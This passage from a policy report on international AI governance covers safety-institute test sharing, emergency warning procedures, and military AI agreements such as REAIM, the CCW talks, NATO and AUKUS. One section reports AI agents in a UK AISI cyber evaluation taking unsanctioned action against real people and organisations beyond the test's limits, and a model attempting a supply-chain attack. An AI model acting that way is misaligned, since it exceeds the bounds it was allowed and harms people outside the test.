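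The 2024 exercise shows the risk of keeping test questions secret and sharing only the score. The teams found out why their maths scores differed only by reading each other's code and the model's answers. If Britain had run a classified chemistry test and reported that Larch scored 60%, Canada could not have checked from the score alone whether a limit on answer length had lowered the result by ten points. Allies with staff cleared to see each other's secrets could check, but six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes and might have to accept the score without checking it.

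Developers' need to protect secrets is a separate obstacle. OpenAI showed UK AISI how its monitoring works because it expected the institute to help fix it. The same information could help an attacker evade the monitoring, and it is more likely to leak if more governments have it. A company may therefore be willing to open its systems to one foreign institute but not to ten.

Access to the model can also depend on politics. Read literally, the June 2026 order that cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have covered British government testers. An ally that depends on American companies for access could lose it just when the US government considers a model most dangerous.

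### Who would warn whom in an emergency

There is one recent example of a testing emergency, though it involved a government warning a company. During a cyber evaluation that UK AISI began on 25 July 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting such incidents and deciding who must act on them. UK AISI has since examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

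No comparable procedure between governments appears to be public. The Network's stated purpose is to improve measurement, and its members have not announced a duty to warn each other. Britain has promised to share results, but it decides when sharing is appropriate. The six cyber agencies recommend that organisations work with governments and AI developers to collect information about threats, but they set no deadline and name no contact.

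If Canada's institute found that Larch, an American developer's model used in dozens of countries, could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it would call the developer, which might fix the weakness within days. If the developer disagreed about the danger, neither the institute nor CAISSI could overrule it, though the European Commission could investigate it and impose fines.

Other governments would want to know before Monday. They wouldn't need the recipe that Larch gave to ask chemical suppliers to watch for certain orders. But each additional person who knew about the weakness could leak it, and a public warning would tell would-be poisoners which model to use. If people could download Larch, there would be no central fix to wait for, so the case for warning suppliers immediately would be much stronger.

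The Five Eyes could probably pass such a warning within hours, because they already have secure channels and decades of practice. Whether they have agreed to do it for AI is not public. Using those channels would by default leave out Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the EU. It would also bring in the NSA's conflict of interest. If the discovery were a new way to hack power stations, some agencies might want the developer to delay fixing it.

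Network members could agree on a basic procedure without sharing classified results. Each would need a contact who can be reached at weekends and a rule for how serious a finding must be to warrant a call. They would also have to decide how many hours a developer gets to respond before other governments are told. The first message could give the model and version, the type of danger and how confident the testers are, but leave out the test questions and answers. The international standards that Burnham wants from UK AISI would be an obvious place to start.

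## Agreements between states on military AI

Foreign and defence ministries discuss military AI separately from the network in which safety institutes compare tests. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, held under a convention with 128 member countries, could produce a treaty. Dozens of governments have endorsed an American declaration and a series of summit texts, none of which is legally binding. Allies also cooperate through NATO and AUKUS, a defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Two leaders occasionally settle a point themselves, as when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

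### The American declaration of 2023

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024 nearly 60 governments had endorsed it, including many American allies but not China or Russia.

Governments that endorse the declaration promise to conduct legal reviews of military AI and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons. They also promise to give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life and train its users to resist automation bias. They should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

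The declaration added little for the Pentagon, which already had similar rules for weapons in Directive 3000.09. It was more useful to governments that had no policy and needed a template. It is broader than the directive in that it counts decision-support systems as military AI. It therefore covers Larch, the imaginary model that proposes targets to an officer, but it cannot be enforced. The directive, which Pentagon staff must obey, probably does not cover Larch.

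The declaration does not set up inspections, mandatory reports or a complaints procedure, and a government that endorsed it but did nothing to carry it out would face no penalty. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to compare how they were carrying it out.

It is unclear whether the United States still supports the declaration. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced it, and American diplomats at the UN have said they prefer voluntary guidelines, like those in the declaration, to a treaty. But in February 2026 the United States declined to sign a similar text in Spain.

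### The summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
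| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

In The Hague, governments agreed that people remain responsible for military AI and that each country should develop its own policy, but on little else. The more specific Seoul text called for human control over actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons, and for steps to stop AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction.

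The A Coruña text, published by REAIM (2026), describes how AI could protect civilians and help commanders make better-informed decisions, and calls for a better shared understanding of AI's risks. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. Three weeks later, 40 had signed, according to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45.

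The states that did not sign include American allies as well as rivals. Only 24 of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list, and those missing include Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russian territory. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign any joint agreement. So a state that did not sign does not necessarily object to the principles.

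RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. Chinese and American experts still have unofficial ways to talk. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has highlighted one such dialogue, between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Participants can test ideas that diplomats can't yet propose, but they can't commit either government to anything.

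### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The Assembly's votes show how much support there is for a weapons treaty, though its resolutions can't create one.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
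| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to every state |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva draft, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

Support for the resolutions held steady as their requests became more demanding. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but was one of five states to vote against the 2026 one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China did not vote against the 2026 resolution.

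### The draft text

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. States last added one in 2003, on explosives left behind after a war. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair kept revising a single draft, and the number of countries that supported using it as the basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

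The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together". Together, they must be able to identify a target, select it and carry out a deadly attack on it without the operator intervening.

That wording would help with a gap in the Pentagon's rules. If an army connected Larch directly to a fleet of drones, the software and the drones would clearly be one system, even if reviewers received them separately. But if an officer approved each target, even hastily, that approval would probably count as human intervention, and the system would no longer fit the description.

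The legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the experts' new wording may be too broad. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The old wording excluded the station because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, a sensor or program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack, and lawyers might then have to review it as one. The chair told delegates that the two versions meant the same thing. Sari's doubt is reasonable, because modern armies connect sensors to weapons in combinations that change from one attack to the next.

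Other readers were more concerned about material lost during the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the report left out some of the experts' progress, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had been warmer about the draft, crediting the chair with capturing much of the substance of the discussions.

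### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the text and had two plans to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the discussions, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

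Neither plan survived the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his descriptions call for some caution, but he gives a specific sequence of drafts. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the negotiators had put the main parts of Schialer's plan in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant.

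During the night, supporters of a treaty made several concessions on wording. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements in place of a "protocol". Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The conference finished just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

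The parties now have until 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus, and have not decided whether it will be binding. They could still make it a protocol, but Russia or the United States could block that at any later meeting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal this year.

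Campaigners blamed both Moscow and Washington. The evidence against Russia is stronger, because Løvold identifies specific words that Russian delegates reportedly refused to accept on the last night. The evidence against the United States consists of its October vote, its stated preference for voluntary guidelines, and a more general account of its diplomats weakening the text.

The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines after the CCW had produced only weaker rules. The majority could then write strict rules without Russia's agreement. But those rules would bind only the countries that joined, and the ones with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

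### NATO and AUKUS

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for using AI. Members agreed that their systems should be lawful, reliable and traceable, that people should be accountable for them and able to disengage them, and that developers should reduce unwanted bias. In 2022 the alliance created a review board whose tasks included drawing up a certification standard based on the principles, but members do not need NATO certification to use their own weapons.

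Each government writes its own procedures for applying the principles. Britain uses JSP 936, which covers targeting software. The United States uses the Pentagon's own AI principles and Directive 3000.09, which may not cover such software. An American targeting program could therefore go without a review that a nearly identical British one would need, even though both countries signed up to the same six principles.

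The principles matter more now that NATO buys military AI itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven, the targeting system American planners later used in Iran, for its operational headquarters. If officers from several countries use the same program, they need to know who checks its old target files and whose rules set how long a person must look at each proposed target.

ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, describes AI use among NATO's European members as uneven. It argues that they need to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. Doing so would make the alliance less dependent on American companies, but it might also have more incompatible systems and more sets of rules.

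AUKUS is mainly an agreement to develop military technology together. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, organised the first AUKUS AI trial in England in April 2023. The three countries flew a mixed swarm of drones that found and tracked military targets, and engineers retrained the drones' AI models during flight and swapped them between countries. The partners do not appear to have published common rules for using what they develop, so each applies its own. This can cause problems when they exchange models. For example, if Australian engineers retrained a British model during a flight, JSP 936 could require British staff to analyse the change before relying on it, which would take much longer than the retraining.

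### The centre in Rennes

France plans to open an International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) in Rennes in summer 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) lists the centre's subjects as developing military AI, evaluating it and making different countries' systems work together. According to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026), the French armed forces ministry named the centre in a notice for a press briefing on 12 November, where the deputy head of the ministry's AI agency was to present it. NATO does not appear to have announced anything about the centre.

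France wants NATO to recognise ICAID as one of its centres of excellence, which member states fund and run to train staff and advise the alliance. It asked at a difficult time, when NATO was reviewing how it approves new centres and reducing their number, with one in Utrecht due to close. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that France had won over Britain, Germany and Italy despite early American resistance. France hoped for NATO's approval by Christmas, according to the French version, *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026).

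By 24 November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden had joined France as partners in setting up an international AI defence centre, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). Britain had backed the idea a month earlier but is not one of the five founders. Poland joined although it did not endorse the A Coruña text, perhaps because a centre offers practical help that a list of principles does not.

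Joint evaluation could help crews judge how far to trust another country's program. Suppose a Polish program marks a vehicle as 90% likely to be a missile launcher and sends that assessment to a German battery. If the Polish program is right nine times in ten at that score and the Germans' own program only seven times in ten, the German crew could badly misjudge how far to trust the message. Evaluators in Rennes could run both programs on the same images and publish a conversion between their scores for the crews. But nothing announced so far would let the evaluators stop a member from using a program that did badly.

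### If a member broke the rules

Suppose a government that has endorsed all these texts never has its lawyers review Thistle, the imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers without an operator's approval. The government sends Thistle over a crowded town, and the drone destroys a bus.

| Channel | What the other members could do |
|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Criticise the government, or raise the attack at a meeting if there is one |
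| REAIM summits | Criticise it, or leave it off the next guest list |
| CCW | Complain at a meeting; there are no agreed rules on autonomous weapons to apply yet |
| NATO | Demand an explanation, stop sharing data, or keep Thistle out of joint operations |
| AUKUS | Hold back the next piece of software or technology |

Only the two alliances give members something to withhold from a government that breaks its commitments. The other members would still hesitate to withhold it during a war in which they needed that government's help. NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

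The law of war would apply whatever agreements the government had signed. The government's own courts could try the commander, and so could the International Criminal Court if it had jurisdiction. But the investigators would need evidence from the army they were investigating. After the Minab school strike, the American government did not answer the UN mission's questions. With Thistle, investigators would also have to establish whether an operator had approved the attack, and wreckage might not show that.

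### Whether non-binding rules change anything

The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is the best example of a norm spreading without a treaty. Britain, France and the United States made it in 2022, and governments repeated it in Seoul in 2024. China did not endorse the Seoul text, but Xi and Biden agreed to the same principle two months later. American senators now want to write a version of it into law. Nobody can check whether China or the United States is keeping the promise, but an officer told to automate a launch could point to a public commitment by the president.

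Norms can influence even governments that do not formally accept them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. But that influence can fade. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A voluntary declaration on military AI offers weaker protection than a binding treaty, and even a binding treaty can lose members when they fear invasion.

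Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate even though both would gain from cooperating. For example, two rival armies might score 3 points each if both limit their autonomous weapons and 2 each if neither does. If only one does, it scores 1 and its rival scores 4. Each army scores one point more by refusing limits, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. A pledge changes the result only if breaking it loses an army more than that one point, such as through reduced trade or less help from allies.

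Countries can respond to a breach of an agreement on autonomous weapons only if they notice it. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval before attacking looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. This is a serious weakness in any such agreement, and making the agreement legally binding would not fix it.

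Many of the promises in these texts, though, benefit an army whether or not its enemy keeps them, so they are not prisoner's dilemmas. An army that tests Thistle properly, for example, is less likely to hit its own lorries. Voluntary texts can help by giving a small defence ministry a checklist and its testers an argument for more money. They are much less likely to make an army give up a weapon that works. Even when a promise is in a state's own interest, the state may not keep it. The United States endorsed testing in the Political Declaration, but two years later Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that oversees the Pentagon's realistic trials.

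### Who speaks for the evaluators

No AI safety institute appears to have a formal role in any of these channels. Diplomats and defence officials negotiate the texts, and military laboratories run the trials. In France the defence ministry's AI agency is leading the work on the Rennes centre, and the civilian institute, INESIA, has no announced role in it.

Governments could change this fairly easily. Nine countries and the EU belong to the institutes' testing network, and all of the countries except the United States endorsed the A Coruña text. Any of those eight could add an evaluator from its institute to its delegation in Geneva, where states have two years to decide what an instrument on autonomous weapons should contain. For now the closest connection is Dstl, whose scientists help UK AISI assess frontier models and worked on the AUKUS drones.
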